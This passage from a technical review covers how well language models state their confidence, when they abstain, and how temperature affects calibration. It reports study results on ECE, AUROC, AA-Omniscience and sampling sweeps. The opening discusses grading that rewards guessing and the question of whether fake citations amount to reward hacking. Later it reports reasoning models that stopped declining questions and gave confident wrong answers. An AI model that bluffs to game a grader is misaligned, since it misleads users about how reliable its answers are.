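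The claim that grading causes models to bluff has weaker support than the mathematics. The survey shows that popular tests reward guessing, and the proof shows that guessing is then the best strategy, but neither measures how much of the bluffing in current models those tests cause. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, missing knowledge and the reward for not abstaining, but do not separate them by experiment. It proposes separating them by comparing questions about obscure but real items with questions that have no answer. Models are about equally poor at retrieving an answer to either kind, but an honest reply would be different for each.

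Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that open rubrics also have a practical weakness. People who ask a chatbot a question rarely say how much harm an error would do. A model may learn to follow a stated threshold in a test but still have to guess the threshold in ordinary use, where giving the wrong load limit for a lift could do far more harm than expanding an acronym incorrectly.

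## Tests of how well current models state their confidence

A model can follow a rule such as "answer if you are more than 75% sure" only if it can judge its own chance of being right. The simplest test is to ask the model how confident it is, as a percentage, and compare that with how often it is right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, by Noam Michael, Daniel BenShushan, Jacob Bien and Don Moore, reports this test on 11 models. The researchers committed to their main analyses in advance. Five of the models, including OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are marketed as reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The other six, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are chat models. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their preferred answers and got 79% right.

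This nine-point gap hides large differences between the six question sets. The table averages the results of the 11 models on each.

| Question set | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ, science trivia | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| SAT-EN, reading comprehension | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| BoolQ, true-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| LSAT-AR, logic puzzles | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| LifeEval, predicted age at death | 53% | 61% | +7 |
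| HaluEval, judging a given answer | 52% | 69% | +17 |

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the rest. Psychologists have known about this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard–easy effect. The overall gap therefore depends heavily on the mix of questions. A test with more reading comprehension and fewer logic puzzles would have made the same models look better calibrated.

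The models also differed in ways that the averages don't show. Four models solved at least 95% of the logic puzzles, while the other seven solved between 29% and 45%. GPT-4o was right on 36% of them and stated 86% confidence, while o3 was right on 97% and stated 82%. In HaluEval, the researchers supplied each answer but told the model that it had written the answer itself. Almost half of these answers were false. Claude Sonnet 4 stated an average confidence of 96% in them, and o3 stated 54%, which is close to the share that were true.

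Michael and colleagues kept only the questions on which all 11 models gave a usable reply, which left 86 of the 230 logic puzzles. They also dropped 54 replies containing hedges such as "maybe", because their plan had no rule for scoring them. The results therefore leave out some cases in which a model expressed doubt.

### Questions with known odds

The six sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty, so the table cannot show that difficulty itself changes the gap. The researchers designed LifeEval to vary difficulty while keeping the type of question the same. Each question gives a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the age at which the person will die and states the probability that this guess is correct to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.

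Nobody can know when a particular person will die, but US life tables give the odds. Let $q_i(s)$ be the chance that someone of sex $s$ who reaches age $i$ dies at that age, and $S_i(a,s)$ the chance that someone who has reached age $a$ also reaches age $i$. A guess of $k$ years with a margin of $r$ years is then right with probability

$$p(k, r \mid a, s) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a,s)\,q_i(s)$$

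This lets the researchers compare each stated probability with a true probability, not just with a single right or wrong outcome. With a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, but their guesses had a 9.6% chance of being right. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5% confidence, and the true chance was 92.0%.

The models' guesses were about equally good. The best possible guesses would be right 56.8% of the time, and ten of the 11 models scored between 53% and 55%. Their stated confidence varied much more, as five of them show:

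| Model | Chance of being right | Stated confidence | ECE | Hard–easy slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 54.5% | 53.1% | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.19 | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.27 | 1.00 |

The slope measures how much overconfidence rises with difficulty, where difficulty is 1 minus the best achievable chance of being right. It is about 0 if a model's confidence falls as much as that chance does, and about 1 if its confidence stays roughly the same. Claude Haiku 3's confidence barely changed with difficulty. GPT-4o's average confidence was only five points too high, but its slope was 0.60, so the average combines larger errors in both directions, with too little confidence on easy cases and too much on hard ones.

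The reasoning models did much better on LifeEval, with an average ECE of 0.04 against 0.15 for the chat models and a slope of 0.17 against 0.73. Some of them may have learned the life tables in training. Claude Sonnet 4 checked the written reasoning for signs of this and found strong evidence in about 71% of the replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of those from o3. The result for Claude Sonnet 3.7 is more convincing, because the check found strong evidence in only one of its 751 replies. Its ECE was still 0.04 on the 692 replies that showed no sign of the tables.

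### How noise can produce the hard–easy effect

A model can show the hard–easy effect even if its calibration is perfect. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and a model gets 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right. The model has only an internal signal of which kind each question is, and that signal is correct three times out of four.

When the signal indicates an easy question, the chance of being right is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 30% = 75%. When it indicates a hard one, the chance is 45%. The best the model can do is to state these two numbers. It is then right on 75% of the answers it labels "75%" and on 45% of those it labels "45%", so its ECE is 0. But a researcher who sorts the questions by their actual difficulty will find this:

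| Questions | Share labelled "75%" | Share labelled "45%" | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 25% | 67.5% | 90% |
| Hard | 25% | 75% | 52.5% | 30% |

The model looks underconfident by 22.5 points on the easy questions and overconfident by 22.5 points on the hard ones. This happens because confidence based on a noisy signal varies less than accuracy does. Michael and colleagues consider this the simplest explanation of the effect in both models and people.

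Noise of this kind does not explain all of their results. In the example, average confidence and average accuracy are both 60%, because the errors in the two directions cancel out. The chat models in LifeEval stated an average confidence of 66.5% but had a 52.8% chance of being right, a gap of about 14 points that such noise would not produce. The reasoning models stated 53.5% on average and had a 54.2% chance of being right. LifeEval also states the margin in the question, so the model has the information it needs to judge the difficulty. It only has to turn a margin of one year into a suitably low probability, and most chat models did this badly.

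If researchers select questions that models tend to get wrong, they will find overconfidence even in a model that is well calibrated on a broader mix of questions.

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on five benchmarks and reported that the models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. Calibration was good on ARC-Challenge and MMLU, two older tests that are fairly easy for these models, and poor on the harder GPQA and SimpleQA. For each model, expected calibration error (ECE) fell as accuracy rose, with correlations from −0.69 for Claude to −1 for Gemini. If a model always states about 90% confidence, its calibration error is the gap between 90% and its accuracy, so it will look well calibrated on any test where it is right about 90% of the time.

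### Are reasoning models better calibrated?

In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared open models of the same size with different training. Qwen2.5-32B is an ordinary chat model. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B learned by imitating reasoning texts from DeepSeek-R1, and Skywork-32B is the distilled model after further reinforcement learning, which rewards correct solutions. They also compared two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and the chat model DeepSeek-V3. All five models answered problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition for school students, and obscure factual questions from SimpleQA.

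| Model | AIME accuracy | AIME ECE | AIME AUROC | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA ECE | SimpleQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 9.7% | 0.75 | 0.70 | 5.3% | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 65.7% | 0.24 | 0.81 | 7.3% | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Skywork-32B | 51.3% | 0.18 | 0.93 | 6.8% | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23.0% | 0.57 | 0.80 | 21.4% | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.0% | 0.14 | 0.94 | 29.7% | 0.32 | 0.71 |

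In mathematics, the reasoning models were clearly better calibrated than the chat model, and their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones more reliably. On SimpleQA, only DeepSeek-R1 was better than the chat model, while the smaller reasoning models were about the same or slightly worse.

A model's ECE can fall because its accuracy rises, even if the model does not become less confident. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On AIME, this sum is about 85% for Qwen2.5-32B and about 90% for the distilled model. The distilled model's ECE fell by two thirds because its accuracy rose towards its confidence. On SimpleQA, DeepSeek-R1 did become less confident, with a sum of about 62%, compared with 73% for DeepSeek-V3.

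The smaller reasoning models also almost stopped saying "I don't know". Qwen2.5-32B declined 2,492 questions in SimpleQA and FreshQA, another factual test, while the distilled model declined 76 and Skywork-32B declined 63. On the questions that only the reasoning models answered, they were right less than 4% of the time, but their average confidence was roughly 70 to 75%. Most of the new confident errors were on these questions, so a comparison restricted to questions that both kinds of model answered would miss them. DeepSeek-R1 also declined fewer questions than DeepSeek-V3, 81 against 480, and got 11.4% of the questions that only it answered right.

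Reasoning does not always have this side effect. Zeng and colleagues cite OpenAI's comparison of its reasoning model o1 with GPT-4o, in which o1 declined more SimpleQA questions and was better calibrated. GPT-5-mini, also a reasoning model, declined more than half of the SimpleQA questions in the comparison that Kalai and colleagues discuss. The difference probably comes from how the models are trained, since training that rewards only correct final solutions never rewards declining.

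### What happens when models reason for longer

Studies of longer reasoning seem to contradict each other, but they vary the length in different ways and measure different things.

| Study | How the length varied | Task | Result with longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mei and colleagues | Low, medium and high settings for two models | GPQA, graduate-level science | Accuracy up 10.8%, ECE down 5.5% |
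| Mei and colleagues | The same | SimpleQA, obscure facts | Accuracy up slightly, ECE up by much more |
| Zeng and colleagues | Natural differences between answers | Science questions | Lower accuracy and lower confidence, ECE stable up to 10,000 tokens |
| Lacombe and colleagues | Budget of 0 to 24,576 tokens for one model | Predicting experts' confidence in a statement | More overestimation, accuracy up briefly and then down |

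Mei and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini for this experiment. Averaged over the benchmarks, longer reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. Mei and colleagues write in their abstract that models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning, which is true of SimpleQA and of the answers the models got wrong. A plausible reason SimpleQA differs from the other benchmarks is that a model can work out the answer to a science problem but not a date it never learned. It can still find arguments for a guess and then state higher confidence in it. Mei and colleagues suggest that the distribution over continuations collapses onto one path in such cases, but they did not measure this because they relied on stated confidence alone.

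In the study by Zeng and colleagues, the models decided how long to reason, and difficult questions tend to produce long reasoning, so the lower accuracy of long answers does not show that length caused the errors. It is somewhat encouraging that confidence also fell, most clearly in DeepSeek-R1. Calibration error rose modestly beyond 10,000 tokens, but only in the smaller models.

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tested whether models could guess the confidence labels that experts gave to 300 statements in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The labels range from "low" to "very high". Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash guessed 41.7% of them correctly. Its accuracy rose to 45.0% with a small reasoning budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the maximum. It overestimated the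 experts' confidence by 6% without reasoning and by 21.3% with 384 tokens.

A model can be good at this task and bad at judging its own answers, or the reverse, so the title claims more than the experiment supports. The rise from 41.7% to 45.0% is also only ten statements out of 300. Search had a much larger effect than reasoning, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to evidence matters more than thinking time. But the statements come word for word from public reports that print the label at the end of the sentence, so search may simply have found the answers.

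Asking a model to review its own work also gives mixed results, and the wording of the request seems to matter. When Zeng and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 in a second message how confident it was, its ECE on SimpleQA rose from 0.32 to 0.55. Mei and colleagues gave the model its reasoning in a fresh session. A neutral request to consider its uncertainty also increased the calibration error on SimpleQA, but an instruction to look for flaws reduced it. In one example, o3-mini or a similar model had dated a commission by the artist Jasper Johns to 1961 with 75% confidence; the correct year was 1969. On review, the model identified that the reasoning relied on rough biographical guesses and lowered the confidence to 20%. Critical review improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

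Researchers can train a separate program to estimate a model's confidence from its reasoning, instead of asking the model. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) tested more than ten such methods on 347,496 pieces of reasoning from six models, in fields that included medicine, finance and law. The best AUROC was 0.672, a fairly weak separation of right and wrong answers. The best ECE was 0.148, achieved by a different method.

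### Scoring the decision to answer

The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. The most current evidence on the newest models comes from AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. It measures whether models abstain when they should, without having them state their confidence as a percentage. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Models cannot search, and are instructed to answer only if they are confident, since abstaining is better than being wrong.

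Another model sorts the replies into four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model is not certain counts as not attempted. If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of replies in these four groups, the two main measures are

$$\text{net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a} \qquad\qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

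The net score deducts one point for each wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth at the launch in November 2025, when only three of the 36 models tested scored above zero. The leader, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right, so a model that knows a lot can have a high rate with few errors. Suppose one model gets 90 of 100 questions right, gets 8 wrong and declines to answer 2. Its hallucination rate is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Another gets 20 right, gets 16 wrong and declines to answer 64, so its rate is 16 out of 80, or 20%. The second model makes twice as many errors, but its rate is a quarter as high.

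This happens with real models too. The table combines published figures with values calculated from them. For the two older models and the newer ones, the count of answers given excludes partially correct answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Net score | Hallucination rate | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 39% | 49% | −10 | 81% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, 2025 | 16% | 22% | −6 | 26% | 58% |
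| Gemini 4 Carbon (high), October 2026 | 59% | 5% | 54 | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max), October 2026 | 68% | 22% | 46 | 69% | 24% |

GPT-5's hallucination rate was three times that of Claude 4.5 Haiku, mainly because GPT-5 declined to answer less often. When the two models did answer, they were wrong about equally often.

The 2026 figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a revised version launched in October. It leaves out questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower and the results are not directly comparable with the older ones. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score at 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) confused the net score with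 the hallucination rate when it called Carbon the least likely to hallucinate.

Which model is better depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. Out of every hundred questions, Fable answers about nine more correctly than Carbon and about 17 more incorrectly, so it would score higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half a point. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon are even more closely matched in figures from Tom's Hardware's *Google Gemini 4 Argon*, apparently from the earlier version of the test. Astra had 63% accuracy and a 51% hallucination rate, and Argon had 51% and 15%. Both have a net score of about 44, although Astra gave more than twice as many wrong answers.

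Carbon's result shows that a current model can decline many of the questions it would get wrong and still answer most of the others. But the test records only whether a model answered, so an answer given with 55% confidence counts the same as one given with 99% confidence. A model could do well on this test and still give poorly calibrated percentages when a user asks for them.

### Why the cause remains unclear

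Several things could explain the overconfidence on hard questions. Michael and colleagues mention noise, relevant facts that a model lacks with no sign that they are missing, and training on the preferences of human raters, who may like a confident tone. Models may also copy the way people express confidence. In LifeEval, 91% of the chat models' confidence figures were multiples of five, as people's estimates tend to be, compared with 61% for the reasoning models. Grading that rewards guesses could also lead to overconfidence.

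Comparing finished models cannot separate these causes, because the models differ in size, data and training. Skywork-32B comes closest to a controlled comparison, since its developers made it by adding reinforcement learning to the distilled model. Implied confidence on AIME fell from 90% to about 70%, but accuracy fell too, and the comparison does not show which part of the added training changed the confidence.

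It is also unclear whether the models' underlying confidence is wrong or they report it inaccurately. For GPT-4o and the two Llama models, Michael and colleagues also recorded token probabilities, which were usually higher than stated confidence and slightly worse calibrated. But these models had written out their reasoning first. Once the text contains "the answer should be C", the next answer token is almost certain to be C, however doubtful the reasoning was. Kim and Kang found the same dependence on earlier text. When a model states 90% confidence on a question it usually gets wrong, researchers therefore cannot tell from the percentage alone whether its underlying confidence is too high or it has overstated a lower one.

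## Experiments that change temperature and sampling

Raising the sampling temperature is the easiest way to make a model's answers more varied, because it requires no training, only a different number in the request. Temperature scaling uses the same formula for a different purpose, and results about one are weak evidence about the other.

Suppose an engineer sets T = 2 for the model in the 1904 Olympics example. If T is the sampling temperature, the model answers Chicago in a third of its runs. With temperature scaling, the model still answers St Louis every time, but its reported confidence falls from 60% to 47%.

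| | Sampling temperature | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| When someone sets it | With each request | Once, after training |
| What it changes | Which tokens the software draws | The confidence read off the scores |
| The model's answer | Can change | Stays the same |
| Questions with known answers | Not needed | Needed |

### How engineers fit temperature scaling

The engineer collects $N$ questions with known answers and records the scores the model gives to the options. A search then finds the one value of $T$ that gives the right answers $y_i$ the highest probability, measured by the log score:

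$$T^* = \arg\min_T \; -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_{i,y_i}(T)$$

The best value is usually above 1 for an overconfident model and below 1 for an underconfident one. If the engineer has only one confidence figure $c$ per answer, the same idea works on the odds:

$$\frac{c'}{1-c'} = \left(\frac{c}{1-c}\right)^{1/T}$$

With T = 2, this takes the square root of the odds.

| Confidence before | Odds before | Odds after | Confidence after |
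|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 9.9 to 1 | 91% |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | 1 to 2 | 33% |

If a model is right on 75% of the answers it gives 90% confidence and 67% of those it gives 80%, a temperature of T = 2 corrects both groups. But a single temperature can only move all confidences towards 50% or all of them away from it. If the model is also right on only 10% of the answers it gives 20% confidence, that confidence needs to be lowered, but T = 2 raises it.

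Dividing the scores by a positive number does not change the order of the rows, so the preferred answer and AUROC stay the same. There is a small exception for AUROC when the method works on the scores of several options, because the order of confidence across questions can change. For example, one question may have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, and another 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19. At T = 2 their top probabilities fall to 0.55 and 0.47, so the first question now has the higher confidence. The order of the answers within each question still cannot change.

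*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) shows what this kind of correction can and cannot do. An activation oracle is a language model that describes in words what another model's internal activity contains. In this test, the other model has learned to hint at a secret word without writing it, and the oracle has to name the word. The task is unusual, but its answers are easy to check. The table gives results for the oracle built on Qwen3-8B, an open model. This oracle was right about 41% of the time. The researchers fitted each correction on half of the answers and measured ECE on the other half. Platt scaling is similar to temperature scaling, but it fits a shift as well as a scaling factor.

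| Confidence score | Raw ECE | ECE after temperature scaling | ECE after Platt scaling | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| Agreement among 20 samples | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| Written number | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.52 |

After Platt scaling, the written number has the lowest calibration error of the three, but its AUROC is barely above chance, so it is almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The corrected number must be close to 41%, the average accuracy on the labelled examples, for nearly every answer. The oracle's original number added almost no information beyond that average.

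The correction also depends on labelled data that resembles the questions the model will face. Torrielli and colleagues fitted it on ten of the secret words and tested it on the other ten. Temperature scaling slightly increased the error in the token probabilities, from 0.17 to 0.18, and Platt scaling reduced it only to 0.13.

Judge models, which decide which of two replies to a question is better, show the same limit on discrimination. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) measured discrimination for seven judges in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, using pairs of one correct and one incorrect reply. The AUROC of a standard token-probability score ranged from 0.44 to 0.64 before temperature scaling and from 0.42 to 0.64 after it. No judge's AUROC changed by more than 0.015.

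A 2026 benchmark of scientific question answering found an extreme case in which models put nearly all their probability on a single token. Rescaling could not recover the missing information, because if a right answer and a wrong one both have a recorded probability of 100%, they have the same confidence at every value of $T$.

### A temperature sweep on forecasting questions

Testing sampling temperature is different because researchers must generate new answers at each setting. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) did this in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* with Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B further trained to predict events. One question is which court will hold the first hearing of a rapper charged with a terror offence. Most prompts also contain several news articles. The model reasons, gives an answer and writes the probability that the answer is right. The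 researchers tell it in the prompt that a Brier score will determine its reward.

The researchers drew ten answers to each of 296 questions at each of ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0, for a total of 29,600 answers. Another language model judged which answers were right and which meant the same thing.

| | T = 0.2 | T = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of samples giving the most common answer | 66% | 30% |
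| Different answers among the ten samples | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Answers in a readable format | 100% | 92% |
| Accuracy | about 37% | 33% |
| Stated confidence | about 50% | about 50% |

As the temperature rose, agreement fell steadily, while accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of 37% up to a temperature of roughly 1.6. The calibration error of the stated confidence was between 0.11 and 0.15 at every setting, and its Brier score was between 0.19 and 0.21. More varied answers therefore didn't make the model's stated confidence more reliable.

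Much of the drop in accuracy at T = 2.0 may be due to formatting. If the 8% of answers that were unreadable were counted as wrong, the model got about 36% of the readable ones right.

The flat accuracy is a little surprising, because in the worked example from the theory section, where the probabilities are correct, raising T from 0.5 to 2 lowers accuracy from 53% to 40%. A plausible explanation is that the forecasting model's extra variety appeared mainly on questions it would have got wrong anyway, where replacing one wrong guess with another doesn't change accuracy. When the news articles contained the right answer, the model was right 86% to 94% of the time, and those answers probably stay the same at a higher temperature. When the articles did not contain it, the model was right only 26% to 33% of the time.

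Results from a larger model in the same family fit this explanation. Sarfati and colleagues made Eternis-Forecaster 32B answer without reasoning and computed the entropy over its eight most probable answers. They then sorted 302 questions into thirds.

| Entropy of the immediate answer | Right without reasoning | Right after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 54% | 56% |
| Middle | 35% | 39% |
| High | 9% | 13% |

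The model is rarely right when its probabilities are widely spread, so the spread is a useful warning here. But when the immediate answer was wrong, the right one was usually not among the candidates. Sampling more widely from those candidates adds variety but is unlikely to find the right answer.

### Why stated confidence hardly moves

A model writes a probability as text, and it does not receive the sampling temperature as an input. Suppose it writes "50%" with probability 0.6, and "40%" and "60%" with probability 0.2 each. A higher temperature makes "40%" and "60%" more common, but equally so, and the average stays at 50%. Temperature could shift the average if the probabilities were lopsided, or if different reasoning led to different figures.

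The forecasting models' stated confidence seems to depend mostly on the question. When the 32B model answered without reasoning, its average stated confidence on each question was almost the same as when it reasoned. The rank correlation between the two sets of averages was 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical ordering of the questions. This makes it less surprising that adding randomness to the reasoning also barely changes the stated confidence.

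Whether the confidence figure should change with temperature depends on what it refers to. It can be the probability that this particular answer is right, or the probability that the model would give a right answer if asked the same question again with the same settings. Matching the second probability is called capability calibration. The right answer to the 1904 question is St Louis, so the second probability is 78% at T = 0.5, 60% at T = 1 and 47% at T = 2. The confidence that "Chicago" is right should be low at all three temperatures.

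By this standard, average confidence should have stayed steady in the forecasting sweep, as it did, because average accuracy barely changed up to T = 1.6. But confidence was too high, at about 50% when accuracy was 37%. These averages don't show whether confidence should have changed on individual questions, because the model's chance of success may have risen on some and fallen on others.

Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether the model's internal activity gives a better estimate of whether an answer is right than the confidence the model states. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads this activity, to predict whether each answer was right. On 3,020 answers to a slightly different set of test questions, sampled at T = 1, the probe's calibration error was 0.044, against 0.093 for the stated confidence. Answers with a stated confidence of 93% were right 70% of the time, and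 those at 75% were right 44% of the time. The probe was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.76 for both.

Part of the probe's advantage comes from training on labelled answers, which were not used to adjust the written confidence. In a separate mathematics test, the researchers used labelled data for both methods, with a model already trained for calibration. After correction, the written confidence had a slightly lower calibration error than the probe (0.125 against 0.143). The probe still separated right answers from wrong ones better than any other score they tried.

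### Choosing a temperature for agreement

Agreement among samples depends directly on the sampling temperature, so anyone who uses agreement as a confidence score also sets the confidence level when they choose the temperature. Greedy decoding should produce 100% agreement on every question, which makes the calibration error equal to the share of wrong answers. Raising the temperature lowers average agreement, which at some point falls below the model's accuracy.

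Two studies found this pattern. Radharapu and colleagues varied the temperature of their judge models from 0 to 1.5. Calibration error was highest at 0 and, for most models, lowest at about 0.7. Torrielli and colleagues tested four oracles, each on 6,000 combinations of secret word and prompts, and drew 20 answers per question. The table gives the calibration error of the agreement score.

| Oracle | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.5 | T = 2.0 |
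|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.33 | 0.10 | **0.06** | 0.08 | – |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.13 | – |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.10 | **0.08** |

The two oracles without a bold figure did best at temperatures between these columns, Gemma-3-27B at 1.3 and Gemma-2-9B at 1.75. Across the four oracles, the best temperature ranged from 1.0 to at least 2.0, the highest tested. A temperature of 0.7, which suited most of the judges, would have been a poor choice for three of the four oracles.

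Even among the judges, one temperature did not suit every model. At T = 0.7, when confidence was measured by how often a judge's samples agreed, the Llama judges looked overconfident and the Qwen judges underconfident. Qwen 32B picked the right reply in about 96% of the mathematics pairs, but its samples disagreed far more often than that accuracy warranted, so the calibration error of its agreement score there was roughly 0.3.

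Torrielli and colleagues propose choosing the temperature at which average agreement is closest to accuracy on a few secret words for which the answer is known. When they repeated this 200 times with different random choices of words, five labelled words were enough to bring the calibration error on the rest close to the best value in the sweep. When no labels are available, they recommend T = 1, where the worst result for any oracle was 0.18. Every other method that lets the oracle write its answer freely had a worse result on at least one oracle.

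This procedure resembles temperature scaling, since both use labelled data to choose one number that brings confidence into line with accuracy. But it changes the answers as well, and the best setting for calibration may not be the best one for anything else. Qwen3.6-27B shows the conflict clearly:

| Qwen3.6-27B oracle | T = 0.5 | T = 1.0 | T = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE of agreement | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
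| Brier score | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Accuracy | 23% | 23% | 17% |

Raising the temperature from T = 1 to T = 2 halves the calibration error, but the oracle gets fewer answers right and its confidence is a less reliable guide to which ones they are. The Brier score hardly improves. Someone who mainly wants to know which answers to check would do better to sample at T = 1 or below and correct the confidence afterwards. Accuracy here is measured on the most common answer among the 20 samples, and choosing an answer by vote has its own effects, separate from those of temperature.

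### Whether a higher temperature brings out a second answer

Someone who asks a question only once can't see whether the model's answers agree across samples. A higher temperature would still help that person if it led the model to mention more possibilities in one reply.

*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes a test of this, although the researchers ran it only to check that their results did not depend on the sampling settings. They collected 1,094 questions about obscure facts on which published sources disagree. For example, some sources give Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. The model cannot consult the sources and is told to report every value it recalls if reputable sources differ. Recall is complete if the reply contains all the documented answers and no wrong ones.

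| Model | Complete recall, T = 0 | Complete recall, T = 1 | Failed recall, T = 0 | Failed recall, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 15.8% | 16.0% | 26.7% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 20.9% | 20.7% | 22.7% | 23.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 22.5% | 22.7% | 23.0% | 24.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 11.3% | 11.8% | 30.4% | 29.5% |

Complete recall changed by less than half a point in every model, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Failed recall, which covers replies with a wrong answer or with none of the documented ones, changed by at most 1.4 points. The remaining replies, which made up more than half of each model's total, gave one documented answer and left out another.

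Temperature had almost no effect on how many accounts of a fact a single reply contained. It may still have changed which account the model gave, in which case asking the question repeatedly could have produced both. Pan and colleagues did not test this or measure confidence. Turning on the models' reasoning had a much larger effect in some cases. It raised complete recall by 12.9 points for GPT-OSS-120B and by 14 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, a proprietary OpenAI model.

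### Entropy calibration and long text

The answers in these tests are short. In a long reply, small errors in the probabilities have time to build up.

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, study this through a comparison of two averages. One is the entropy of the text a model generates, which is the average surprise it would register at its own output. The other is its log loss on text by people, the average surprise at theirs. With $\hat p$ for the model's distribution over texts and $p$ for the human one, the gap is

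$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \hat p}\,[-\ln \hat p(y)]}_{\text{entropy of the model's text}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\,[-\ln \hat p(y)]}_{\text{log loss on human text}}$$

A model is entropy-calibrated if the gap is zero. If the gap is positive, the model's output is more random than its success at predicting human text would justify.

The model with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.90. If people who write about the 1904 Games name the three cities in the same proportions, its log loss is also 0.90 and the gap is zero. If they write St Louis 90% of the time, Chicago 7% and Paris 3%, the log loss is 0.61 and the model has too much entropy. A model with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.11. If people name the cities 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, its log loss is 1.85 and it has far too little entropy.

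Like the theorems on hallucination, entropy calibration compares the model with how people write. It does not directly measure whether the text is true. It also compares only totals, so two errors in opposite directions can cancel and leave a gap of zero.

Earlier research found that models' entropy per token rises as they generate longer text, while the quality of the text falls. This can happen when sampling occasionally draws a token that no sensible writer would use. The text so far then looks unlike the training data, so the model spreads probability over more tokens, and another odd token becomes more likely. If each token has a 0.5% chance of sending the text off course, the chance that this has happened at least once is 39% after 100 tokens and 92% after 500.

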